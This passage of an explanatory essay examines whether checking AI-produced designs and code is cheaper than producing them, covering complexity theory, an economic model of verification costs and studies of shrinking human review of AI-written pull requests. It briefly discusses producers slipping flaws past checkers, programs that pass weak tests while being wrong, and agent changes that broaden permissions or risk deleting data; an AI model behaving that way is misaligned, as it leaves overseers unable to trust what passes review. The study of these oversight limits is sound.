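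Grouping can also make checking errors easier to find. In Son and colleagues' trials, an automatic checker failed two sound designs because it couldn't find their mass in the files. An engineer who saw them in a group labelled "mass missing" would know what to fix, but if they were grouped with the designs that were too heavy, she would probably not look further.

So the saving depends on whether the members of a group are alike in the way that matters. Most of Bun's regressions came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. One involved an assertion, a line that checks whether something is true while the program runs. In Zig, the code inside Bun's assertions ran in every version of the program. The Rust form that replaced it is left out of the version users receive, along with any code inside it. This does no harm for most assertions, but one of them also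 added a file to the list Bun uses to update a web page during development. That step stopped happening for users but still worked in the programmers' test version. A reader who had approved the translation of assertions as a group would have approved that one too.

Grouping saves little time if candidates fail for unrelated reasons or because of combinations of choices. A rib and a hole may each be harmless alone but weaken the bracket when close together. With 20 choices there are 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and a reason that holds for one combination may not hold for another.

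If the machine sorts the rejections and names the groups, the reader is again relying on its summary and has to open some of the cases to check the labels. An author can sort the material by hand only when it is short enough. The developer of Buz, a project that continues the Zig version of Bun, opposes using AI in programming. According to OpenNET's *Представлены Buz и Cruller*, he still plans to use AI tools to clean up the old code, because he considers it unrealistic to sort through about 600,000 lines by hand.

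## Is checking a design cheaper than producing it?

An engineer doesn't need to read a million reasons for rejecting other designs if she can check the winning one directly, and some answers are quick to confirm. A sudoku may take an hour to solve, but anyone can check the finished grid in a minute or two by making sure each row, column and box contains every digit from 1 to 9. Factorisation is also quicker to check than to do. Someone looking for two smaller whole numbers that multiply to 8,051 could divide it by each prime number in turn and would succeed at the 23rd attempt, with 83, but confirming that 83 × 97 is 8,051 takes only one multiplication.

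### Problems with quick checks

Computer scientists classify problems by how fast the work grows as the problem gets bigger. A problem is in the class P if a computer can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of its size n, such as n³. A yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check that quickly. For the question "Does this sudoku have a solution?", the certificate is a filled-in grid. Checking a certificate can take far fewer steps than searching for one. If n is 60, a check that takes n³ steps takes 216,000, but a search through every combination of 60 yes-or-no choices might have to try more than a billion billion.

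Every yes-or-no problem in P is also in NP, because a checker can solve it again. Most computer scientists think some problems in NP are not in P, which would mean that some answers are much harder to find than to confirm, but nobody has proved it. Even a proof wouldn't mean that checking is usually easy, because NP contains only problems whose "yes" answers are quick to check.

A small change to the question can also make the answer much harder to check. If a delivery firm wants a route through 60 towns that is under 1,000 km, anyone can check a proposed route by adding up the distances. But if the firm wants the shortest route, the checker has to show that no other route is shorter, and nobody knows a quick way to do that for every map. Similarly, an engineer can weigh a bracket in a minute, but she can't easily show that no lighter bracket would have worked.

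In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei gives examples of how the effort of checking a task compares with the effort of doing it. Some tasks, like sudoku, are much easier to check than to do. For others, the effort is similar. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, and following someone else's data-processing program takes about as long as writing one. A few tasks take longer to check. A diet of bison and broccoli can be proposed in a sentence, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

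Wei thinks that AI will improve fastest at tasks that are easy to check, because a machine that learns by trial and error needs a score for every attempt. The best tasks for this have five properties:

- people agree on what a good solution is
- a check takes seconds
- many checks can run at once
- the score closely tracks the quality of the solution
- the score can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them

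One of his examples is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a given size. Google's AlphaEvolve worked on this problem by generating and testing programs. He expected AI to solve every solvable problem of this kind within a few years.

His examples sometimes make checking look easier than it is. He notes that a team of engineers needs many years to write the code for a website like Instagram, while a layperson can quickly tell whether the website works. But a layperson who sees the photos load still can't tell whether the site is leaking passwords.

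Wei also points out that people can make checking easier by preparing for it, for example by writing an answer key or a set of tests. This preparation takes time, so it is more worthwhile when there are many candidates. If tests take 40 hours to write and save two hours of reading per candidate, it takes 20 candidates to recover the time spent writing them. Sumner's port of Bun benefited from tests that already existed.

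### One failure and every possible input

A checker can show that a design is flawed by finding one case in which it fails, but she has to cover every case to show that it is sound.

Suppose a program finds the midpoint of two whole numbers by adding them and halving the sum. A computer that stores whole numbers in the usual 32 bits can't hold one above 2,147,483,647. If both inputs are 2,000,000,000, the sum is too large and the program fails, which anyone can confirm by running it once. But showing by testing alone that a corrected version never fails would require trying all 2⁶⁴ pairs of inputs, which would take about 585 years at a billion tests a second.

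A short argument can sometimes replace all those tests. If neither number is negative, the program can halve the difference between them and add the result to the smaller one. No number in that calculation exceeds the larger input, so nothing can overflow. But many programs have no argument this simple, or none that anyone has found.

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that no automatic checker can correctly determine, for every possible program and in a finite time, whether what the program computes has a given property, such as never including a negative number. *Rice's theorem* applies to any such property that some programs have and others don't.

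The proof relies on an earlier result of Alan Turing's, that no program can determine for every other program whether it eventually stops. Suppose someone had a perfect checker for "never outputs a negative number":

1. Take any program X.
2. Write a new program, Y, that runs X and then outputs −1.
3. If X stops, Y outputs a negative number. If X runs forever, Y never outputs anything.
4. The checker's answer about Y therefore reveals whether X stops.

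A perfect automatic checker would have to do what Turing proved impossible, so any automatic checker that always gives an answer must wrongly accept or wrongly reject at least one program.

Rice's theorem doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular program is correct, as with the midpoint program, and it doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, such as its length. It also allows a checker to answer "don't know", or to reject some sound programs so that it never accepts a flawed one. The compiler for Rust, the language Bun moved to, takes the second approach to memory errors in ordinary code, so programmers sometimes have to rewrite safe code because the compiler can't prove it is safe.

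The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so in principle someone could check them all. That doesn't help much in practice, because even one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states.

Even in theory, finding faults is easier than ruling them out. For example, a tester may want to check that a program never outputs a negative number. If she keeps running it on more inputs and for longer, she will eventually see a negative output if there is one, but if there is none, she will never know when she can stop.

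### Can the checker send a design back?

Some AI safety researchers argue that checking isn't generally easier than producing. They cite Turing's proof that no method can tell, for every program, whether it stops. Writing a program that stops is easy, since one line that prints "hello" is enough. In their view, people believe that checking is easier because they usually think of problems like sudoku, which they already know how to check.

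Critics reply that it's unfair to compare the work of producing one program with the work of judging every possible program, including very strange ones. Someone who orders a program can reject any that she can't understand and ask for a simpler one. Similarly, an engineer who can't tell whether a bracket is just above or just below 0.2 kg can ask for one that weighs 0.15 kg.

A reviewer can also ask for evidence that makes a design easier to check. Multiplying 83 by 97 to get 8,051 is easy, but someone who receives only 8,051 and has to confirm that it is the product of two primes must do the harder work of factoring it. Factoring a number hundreds of digits long can be beyond any computer available today. But if the sender includes the two factors, the check is easy. So how much work a check takes depends partly on what the producer provides, which is the idea behind machine-checked proofs.

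The strongest argument that checking can be harder than producing applies when a producer is trying to get something past the checker, or when a search selects designs because they pass. Asking for another attempt doesn't help if the checker can't see that anything is wrong. Writing secure software is easier than confirming that a stranger's software is secure, because the checker has to search all of it for what may be a single hidden weakness.

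A fault is usually much easier to confirm than to find, so a second expert or another AI system can help the checker by pointing faults out. This also makes it practical to pay people for finding them. But confirming the reported faults doesn't show that none remain, and a programmer who fixes each one and asks for another may never know when she has finished.

An engineer who can insist on simple designs with good evidence will often find that checking takes less work than designing, though she will have to reject some good designs that are hard to explain. She is in a much worse position if she has to accept whatever design she is given, or if the producer gains by hiding faults. People who know the subject well still disagree about which situation is more common. One commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, a post about one researcher's disagreements with Paul Christiano,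 who works on AI safety, found it funny that so many smart people disagree on whether questions usually have easily verifiable answers.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, argues that a person or program that checks a proof can also make mistakes, so someone has to check the checker, then check whoever did that, and so on. He concludes that people can have only probabilistic confidence in proofs and software. This seems right, but it rules out only certainty. An engineer approving a bracket only needs the chance of failure to be low enough, and she already accepts some risk from the metal, the bolts and her own arithmetic.

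### Why some checks are expensive

*9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* compares dividing tasks into "easy to verify" and "hard to verify" with dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens. Designs can likewise be hard to check for several reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Checking a design can take skilled work because a reviewer may have to figure out why each part is there before she can tell whether it belongs. Clearer designs and better explanations can reduce the effort.

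Physical testing takes materials and equipment as well as time. A faster computer would shorten the hour that NASA's software took to design a bracket, but not the days or weeks it takes to make one. A laboratory can test several parts in parallel if it can afford to, though each destructive test uses up a part.

Checking for delayed effects is harder to speed up. Ten laboratories can't find out in a month what a diet does over ten years. They can measure something that shows up sooner, such as blood pressure, but then someone has to establish that it predicts the later outcome. The economists Catalini, Hui and Wu give the example of thalidomide, a drug that chemists could make before biologists could check its long-term side effects.

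The specification can also be wrong, and checking a design against it won't reveal the error. According to *LLM verification* (2025), checking takes little effort when human judgment is the standard and a lot when the answer depends on the world. A client can look at a poster and say whether she likes it. But many specifications, including the one for NASA's mirror bracket, require both kinds of check.

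### When production gets cheaper and checking doesn't

In 2026 the same three economists built a model of what happens if AI makes work cheap to produce while people still have to check it. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, give every task two costs:

cost to automate = i / K

cost to verify = w × t / S

Here i is the difficulty of automating the task, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K represents computing power and the knowledge available to machines. In the other formula, w is an expert's wage, t is the time before anyone can tell whether the work was good, and S is the expert's experience. t might be milliseconds for an error that a compiler catches, or years for an investment in a new company.

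If K doubles, the cost of automating each task halves, but the cost of checking it stays the same. A machine does a task more cheaply than a person when automating it costs less than the wage w. People can afford to check the result when checking costs less than B, the most that anyone will pay for it.

The table applies these two tests to 100 imaginary tasks.

| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
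|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | 40 | 30 |
| Expensive to automate | 10 | 20 |

Catalini and colleagues define the "measurability gap" as the share of tasks that are cheap to automate minus the share that people can afford to check. In this example it is 70% − 50% = 20%. The 30 tasks that are cheap to automate but that nobody can afford to check are more worrying, and the economists agree that this group drives the risk. If K grows until all 100 tasks are cheap to automate and nothing else changes, this group grows to 50 tasks and the gap to 50%.

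More experience doesn't always make checking cheaper. An expert with twice the experience can check a design for half the cost at the same wage, but her wage may be higher. If wages grow as experience to the power of 1.5, doubling her experience multiplies her wage by 2.83 and the cost of her check by 1.41.

The economists also expect experience to become scarcer. Junior staff learn to judge work by doing it, and they get less practice when machines do it. Unless training or simulated practice makes up for this, S falls and every check costs more.

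Much of this follows from how the economists wrote the formulas. They divide the cost of automating a task by K, so enough computing power makes every task cheap to automate. K doesn't appear in the cost of checking, so more computing power can't make checks cheaper in the core model. They take the wage and the budget for checks as fixed, and they assume both the loss of practice and that cost rises in proportion to delay. They defend the last assumption on the ground that an expert remains responsible until the result is known, even if she spent only an afternoon on the check. But a ten-year wait needn't cost ten times as much as a one-year wait, especially if most faults show up early.

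There is better evidence that AI is improving at producing work. In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, an article from the MIT Sloan School of Management, Seb Murray reports figures the economists cite, which show that AI tools went from solving 4.4% of the problems in SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks, to 71.7% in a year. These figures measure ability and not cost directly, but they support the idea that machines can take over more tasks.

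The evidence on experience is less direct. Catalini and colleagues cite a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, and lower demand for freelance writing and coding. Both findings are consistent with juniors losing practice, but neither shows that future experts will be worse at checking or measures the cost of a check.

AI might also make checking easier. *LLM verification* suggests that language models may be better at refereeing papers than at writing them. Catalini and colleagues consider AI checkers in an extension of their model, but assume that the checkers often share the blind spots of the AI that did the work. If AI checkers were instead reliable and independent, the gap could shrink as computing power grew.

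### Review at three to four times generation

For *When Review Alone No Longer Scales*, Stolze and Strässle (2026) interviewed five people working in software. One of them, the chief technology officer of a small team, estimated that when AI writes a whole change in one go, reviewing it by hand typically takes three to four times as long as generating it.

At that rate, a change that takes 20 minutes to generate takes 60 to 80 minutes to review, for a total of at most 100 minutes. If a programmer would have spent four hours writing the change herself, AI has still made the work much faster. Review may take up a larger share of the total simply because writing has become so fast.

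The same person estimated that two thirds of the time goes into refining the specification. If both estimates describe the same jobs, generation takes about 7 or 8% of the time and review about a quarter.

Other interviewees described what makes review slow. One said that code can be "functionally correct, but nobody understands why". Another could no longer change parts of a system because he couldn't trace why they had been put there. On one of his projects, AI-generated changes built up for months without enough review, until his team had to discard and rewrite a substantial feature. He thought they might have noticed the problem earlier if they had produced less code.

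The sample is small and informal. Stolze and Strässle found the five interviewees by surveying one institution's computer science alumni, and one of the five is also a co-author. The ratio is one person's estimate, and nobody timed the reviews. The paper also cites an experiment with 151 professional developers that found no significant difference in how easily other people could maintain code written with and without AI, so the difficulties the interviewees described don't arise everywhere.

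### When a check is worth its cost

A check can be worth doing even if it costs more than the design did. What matters is whether it prevents more loss than it costs:

p × d × L > C

Here p is the chance that the design has a serious flaw, d is the chance that the check catches it, L is the loss avoided by catching it, and C is the cost of the check. If one design in 1,000 has a flaw, the check catches 60% of flaws, and each catch avoids a loss of $1 million, the check is worth up to

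0.001 × 0.6 × $1,000,000 = $600

An engineer who costs $100 an hour could spend up to six hours checking a design, even if the machine produced it for a dollar. The $600 cost of those hours would be a sensible value for the budget B in the economists' model.

False rejects reduce the check's value. If the check also fails 2% of sound designs, and each false reject costs $5,000 to sort out, the added cost averages about $100 per design. The check is then worth up to $500.

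A second check is usually worth less than the first. If the first catches 60% of flaws, about four flawed designs in 10,000 remain. A second check that catches 60% of those is worth about $240, ignoring false alarms. If it catches only flaws that the first check already catches, it is worth nothing.

The chance of a flaw, p, is often the hardest number to estimate. The original check is worth $6,000 if p is 1 in 100, but $60 if p is 1 in 10,000. A company can estimate p from its record with similar designs, but a new machine or a new kind of design may not have much of a record.

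The answer also depends on who bears the loss. If a company would pay for only a tenth of the damage, the $600 check is worth $60 to it, and the company may reasonably skip the check even though society would be better off with it. Catalini and colleagues favour stricter liability and insurance because both give companies a reason to spend more on checks.

Even when every check is worth its cost, there may not be enough people to do them all. At six hours each, checking 10,000 designs would take 60,000 hours, or 30 years of full-time work for one person. Reviewers should start with the checks that prevent the most loss per hour, so a one-hour check worth $300 should come before a six-hour check worth $600. The technology officer whom Stolze and Strässle interviewed similarly thought that line-by-line understanding of the code might be unnecessary for a short-lived prototype, but that someone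 should understand every statement in a change to how a database stores its records.

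## What do human reviewers miss, and what happens when output outruns them?

Whether a check is worth doing depends partly on d, the chance that it catches a flaw. When a person does the checking, d varies with how often she finds a flaw, how long she has been looking and how much she has to look at.

### Rare flaws, long shifts and large changes

People are more likely to miss things they rarely see. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did.

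In 1,000 images, that means missing 35 of 500 tools in the first case and three of ten in the second. Fewer tools are missed in total when they are rare, but each one is about four times as likely to be missed. People who rarely find anything become quicker to answer "nothing there", so their rate of false accepts rises and their rate of false rejects falls. If the same happens in design review, an engineer whose software improves will see fewer flawed designs but catch a smaller share of them.

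Experts also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

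Reviewers probably miss a larger share of serious flaws when these are rare, but we can't use the percentages from X-rays and mammograms to estimate how large that share is. A radiologist knows roughly what a tumour looks like, while a design can be flawed in a way that nobody has seen before. Code reviewers also find many minor faults, which may keep them alert or may use up their attention.

The classic experiment on tiredness is less relevant. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second. The task resembles watching a machine's output as it appears, but someone reading a design can stop, go back or take a break, so Fagan's two-hour limit on inspection meetings is a better guide.

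The evidence on large changes applies most directly because it comes from programmers at work. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) cite earlier research showing that the size of a change affects both reviewers' load and how well they detect defects. Cisco's reviewers, for example, reported fewer defects per 1,000 lines when they reviewed more code at once. Nobody knew how many defects that code contained, so planting the same fault in a short change and a long one would be a better test.

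### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company sells a customer-support platform, employs several hundred engineers and sets no limit on their use of AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of its developers and their 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

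The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew, from 35 to 61 lines, so the increase didn't come from developers splitting their work into smaller pieces.

Some of this increase might have happened without AI. To estimate AI's part in it, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after she started using Cursor or Claude Code, two AI programming tools. They then allowed for what happened in the same months to colleagues whose use of AI hadn't changed. If a developer's output rose by 30% while her colleagues' rose by 10%, the method would attribute a rise of about 18% to AI (1.30 / 1.10 = 1.18). The calculation uses logarithms:

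log(y) = a + m + b × A

Here y is a developer's pull requests in a month, a is her usual level, m is whatever affected everyone that month, and A is 1 if she used AI and 0 if she didn't. He and colleagues estimated b at 0.201, an average rise of 22%. A more detailed version of the model separates the immediate effect of starting to use AI, about 12%, from a gain that grows with use. Together these came to 46% at the level of use in April 2026.

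The method assumes that developers who took up AI would otherwise have followed the same path as their colleagues. The adopters' output was flat before they started, which supports this assumption. But they chose when to start, and someone who took up AI in the same month that she decided to work harder would make AI look more effective than it is. Two stricter methods gave estimates of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual 5% level, though He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

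Reviewers had to deal with the extra output whatever caused it. The company's pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%. Over the same period, the share that got an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%, overtaking human review soon after the announcement.

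The share of pull requests on which a human reviewer commented also fell, from about 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at around half. The table applies these percentages to the growth in volume, assuming that the earlier percentages held in early 2025.

| What reviewers did | Per 100 pull requests in early 2025 | Per 310 in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
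| Approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review | 11 | 99 |

People commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before, but the number that nobody reviewed grew ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month and approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

A reviewer may read a change carefully for an hour and approve it without comment. But a reviewer who reads twice as many changes just as carefully should find more to comment on, unless the changes have improved or an AI reviewer has already pointed out the problems. We can't tell from the records which of these happened.

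The company also became faster by sending fewer changes to careful reviewers. At the peak in 2025, the slowest tenth of its pull requests took at least 66 hours to complete, and this threshold then fell. For pull requests with human comments, the threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the rise. Late in the study, the company began approving some changes automatically.

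### Why a steady merge rate says little about quality

Developers merged 91% of pull requests at the start and 85% at the end, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. They don't take this as evidence that quality held up, because reviewers decide what gets merged and the reviewing had changed. If reviewers approve code more readily, the merge rate can stay high even when the code gets worse.

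Reverts, which undo an earlier change, are more informative because they happen after the merge. Their share of all pull requests fell slightly, but He and colleagues estimate that the number of reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times its earlier level. The share fell because pull requests per developer rose more, to an estimated 1.8 times. A revert also requires someone to notice the fault.

The researchers also looked for later repairs. In the week after an AI-written change was merged, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's code than after other changes. The author was also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, which suggests the author was just busier. Bug fixes grew faster than other work overall, but it was unclear whether they repaired old or new code.

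He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but say that their measures could miss defects, service failures and code that is hard to maintain. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) compared 2,275 merged changes by AI agents with 2,275 by people in open-source projects and found that the agents' changes introduced bugs at a similar or lower rate. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a less reassuring study, in which programmers changed agents' code less often than human code, but their changes were more often corrections.

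### How much AI-written code do people review?

By June 2026, AI agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, according to GitHub figures in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026). Reviewing each one for ten minutes would take 2.8 million hours, a month's work for about 17,000 people.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, measured how much review such changes get. They want auditors to test whether AI researchers understand the work they approve, and as part of their case they analysed open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. They counted a merged pull request as reviewed if someone other than its author had formally reviewed it within eight weeks. These are their review rates for June 2026, excluding accounts that merged unusually large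 numbers of changes:

| Method of averaging | No trace of AI use | Traces of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Every pull request counts equally | 78.8% | 71.2% |
| Each project counts by its number of core contributors | 78.2% | 78.1% |

The gap disappears under the second method. To see how this can happen, suppose two projects have ten contributors each. People review 80% of changes in the strict project and 50% in the lax one, regardless of whether a human or an AI wrote them. The strict project merges 900 human-written changes and 100 AI-written ones, while the lax project merges 100 human-written changes and 900 AI-written ones. If every change counts equally, people reviewed 77% of the human-written changes and only 53% of the AI-written ones. Averaging the two projects' review rates instead gives 65% for both kinds.

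Counting every change equally is the better way to estimate how much AI-written code nobody has read. The other method is better for testing whether reviewers in a typical contributor's project are more lenient towards AI-written code. Both comparisons are imprecise because many AI tools leave no trace, so some changes in the "no trace" column are also AI-written.

Bodkin and colleagues also found that reviewers' comments per 1,000 lines fell from 3.96 in early 2024 to 1.82 for changes with no trace of AI and 1.44 for changes with traces of it. Much of the drop is because changes got longer. By their totals, the average reviewed change grew from about 370 lines to 600 without traces of AI and 770 with them, while comments per change fell only from about 1.45 to 1.1. The line counts include files that software generates automatically, which reviewers may sensibly skip. But if the rest of the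 extra code needed reading, it got less attention per line.

Review is most clearly lacking among 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 but only 20% in June 2026. New projects account for much of that fall, since people reviewed 44% of the accounts' changes that June in projects that were active throughout. These accounts' share of all merged changes tripled to 15%. Bodkin and colleagues defined the group by volume alone, so some of its members may not use AI.

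A recorded review does not always involve a person. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compares human and agent pull requests in the same projects and reports that 71% of the agents' pull requests had a review. But in 58% of those cases the only reviewers were other agents, so people took part in reviewing only about 30% of all the agents' pull requests. About a quarter of the comments people wrote were instructions to an agent. These figures may miss some human checking, because a programmer can read a change carefully without leaving a record.

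### Risky and routine changes

A low review rate would be less worrying if people skipped only simple changes, such as spelling corrections, which a project could reasonably accept with little review. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that programmers use agents mainly for repetitive, well-structured tasks, and that narrow, clearly defined changes generally have the highest merge rates.

However, reviewers don't always look harder when more is at stake. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) examines changes to a program that also alter the files controlling how it is installed and run, where a mistake can take a whole service offline. When agents' changes altered these files, human review did not consistently increase. Among pull requests from contributors without special rights in a project, people reviewed 82.7% of those written by humans and 63.6% of those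 written by agents. A large gap remained after the analysis controlled for the size of the change, whether it included tests and how popular the project was.

According to *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026), about a quarter of the changes in which agents moved or removed parts of a system might have destroyed stored data. Of the changes in which agents extended existing set-ups, 24% broadened permissions. A project that wants to save reviewers' time should therefore decide which changes to skip by how much damage they could do, since even a short change can do a lot of damage.

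### Why AI-written changes merge faster in some datasets and slower in others

At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes took 22% longer from start to finish than other changes by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. In open-source projects, however, *On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) found that changes people made with an agent merged in an average of four hours to one day, depending on how much of the project's code the person had written before, compared with 1.8 to 3.7 days for human-only changes. Changes opened by agents alone took 2.4 days.

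Much of the difference comes from changes that nobody else reads. In Gao and colleagues' data, 79% of the merged changes that people made with an agent had no review or comment from another person. Developers who can merge their own work don't have to wait for a reviewer. At He and colleagues' company, AI-written changes were about as likely as others to get a human review, so they were no more likely to avoid that wait.

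An average merge time can hide long waits for review. Suppose 80 of 100 AI-written changes merge unread after an hour, and the other 20 wait 100 hours for a reviewer. The average is 20.8 hours. If every human-written change takes 30 hours, the AI-written ones look faster, although those that someone reviews take more than three times as long. Something similar may be happening in many companies. Faros AI, which sells software for measuring developers' work, found that between organisations' periods of lowest and highest AI use, the median time in review rose by 441.5% and the number of pull requests merged without any review rose by 31.3%.

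The mix of agents also affects the results. In Mazloomzadeh and colleagues' data, developers merged 77% of agents' pull requests overall. But 64% of those pull requests came from OpenAI's Codex, which had a merge rate of 90%, compared with 38% for Devin. Weighting the five agents equally would lower the average to 65%. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) also reports that pull requests from Claude Code waited longest for a first human review, with a median of 12.6 hours.

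Researchers also have to decide whether a developer who reads her own agent's work counts as its reviewer or its author. Agarwal and colleagues found that in 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the work was the developer who had started the agent. The equivalent figure for human pull requests was 21.5%. The rate of independent review was higher or lower for agents' work than for human work, depending on how they classified that developer.

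Developers who close an agent's pull request without merging it may not be rejecting the work. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* examines 60 such pull requests and judges that 16 were never meant to be merged.

Finally, reviewers choose what to spend time on. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 people with experience of code review. Most didn't object to a change just because AI wrote it. They wanted a clear purpose, a limited scope, evidence beyond the automatic tests, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code later. They were more likely to postpone or reject changes that lacked these. So a correct change can wait a long time because it is hard to review.

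### Habit and loss of skill

Reviewers may also become less careful as they get used to an agent. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. The pull requests hadn't gotten smaller, and the approval rate for human-written ones in the same projects fell over the same period.

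Agents improved during these months, which could also explain the rise. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) accounted for the date of each review and found that experience still predicted more approvals. But only 65% of reviewers followed the pattern. Some may have learned which jobs an agent does well and given it more of those, in which case approving more of its work would be sensible.

Agarwal and colleagues found an apparently opposite trend. The share of agents' merged pull requests that no person had reviewed fell from more than half in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, close to the rate for human-written ones. Both findings could be true, because a project can require human review of every change while its reviewers become quicker to approve.

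Over time, people who rely on machines may lose the ability to check them. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating a factory can make the operator's remaining job harder, because the operator has to notice when the system goes wrong and take over, but gets little practice at running it by hand.

In a related programming experiment, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 developers complete tasks with a library that was new to them, and randomly chose half to have an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the developers with AI averaged 50% and the others 67%. Those with AI finished the tasks slightly sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. Bodkin and colleagues quote Shen and Tamkin's conclusion that AI use "impairs conceptual understanding, code reading, and debugging abilities", all of which a reviewer needs.

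This is more direct evidence than the employment figures Catalini and colleagues cited as a sign that future experts will be scarcer. But the experiment was short and measured how much people learned about something new. It doesn't show that a programmer with 20 years' experience will forget how to find a bug, or that the others wouldn't catch up with more practice.

Evidence about experienced people is mostly anecdotal. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". If he is typical, reviewers may be losing knowledge of their programs as well as practice at finding faults. *Who Approved This?* (2026) points out that reviewing spreads this knowledge among the people who maintain a program, which a count of approvals doesn't measure. Someone who approves ten changes without reading them will know less about the program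 when she gets to the eleventh, and will need longer to review it properly.

Research cited by He and colleagues found that the ability to check AI's work is concentrated among experienced developers. A company with a few such developers may notice only when they leave that its other staff have stopped learning to review.

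## How does searching harder for designs that pass a check change what passes?

Even if a reviewer never gets tired, most of the designs she approves will be flawed if nearly all the designs she receives are flawed. Suppose a search generates a million designs, one in 10,000 is sound, and an automatic check passes 95% of sound designs and 1% of flawed ones. The check will pass 95 of the 100 sound designs and 9,999 of the 999,900 flawed ones. Fewer than 1% of the 10,094 designs it accepts will be sound, even though it rejects 99% of the flawed ones.

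The share of accepted designs that are sound is

p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the proportion of candidates that are sound, s is the chance that a sound design passes, and f is the chance that a flawed one passes. The formula doesn't include the number of candidates, so searching longer doesn't by itself make a pass less trustworthy. If a search covered ten million designs from the same source instead of one million, 950 sound designs and 99,990 flawed ones would pass. The share of sound designs among them would be the same, but someone would have ten times as many accepted designs to test.

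The share does change if p or f changes, or if someone adds another check:

| Case | Sound designs accepted | Flawed designs accepted | Share that is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Only one candidate in 100,000 is sound | 9.5 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| The check passes 10% of flawed designs | 95 | 99,990 | 0.09% |
| A second, independent check with the original error rates | 90 | 100 | 47% |

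Searching harder can make both p and f worse. A search that has used up the familiar designs may turn to stranger ones, fewer of which work. If it also uses the check's results to decide what to try next, it will move towards whatever passes, including flawed designs that the check misses. *NOVA* (2026), a mathematical model of discovery by AI, adds that false accepts can affect later candidates when a machine builds on designs that passed.

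The second check in the table is so effective only because it misses different flaws from the first.

### Trying until something passes

A machine that writes code can keep generating programs until one passes the tests. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, examined whether this lets a weak language model match a strong one. They had models write at least 200 programs for each of a set of short Python tasks, and accepted the programs that passed the tests supplied with the tasks. They then ran the accepted programs on a much larger set of hidden tests to see which ones worked.

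The weaker the model, the more of its accepted programs were wrong. One program was supposed to pick out the positive numbers in a list but also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained no decimals.

Making more attempts doesn't raise the share of passing programs that are right. Suppose 10% of a weak model's programs are right and another 5% are wrong but still pass the check. On average, two thirds of what passes is right, whether the model makes ten attempts or ten million. A model that is right 80% of the time on its first attempt will always be more accurate. Stroebl and colleagues found several models that could never have matched the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited computing power.

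They also found that the rate of false accepts rose with the number of attempts. This seems to contradict the formula, but the tasks weren't equally difficult. A model solves the easy tasks in its first few attempts, so the later attempts are all on hard tasks, where sound programs are rarer. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) expresses this for a single problem. The chance that a passing answer is wrong is

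(1 − a) × f / r

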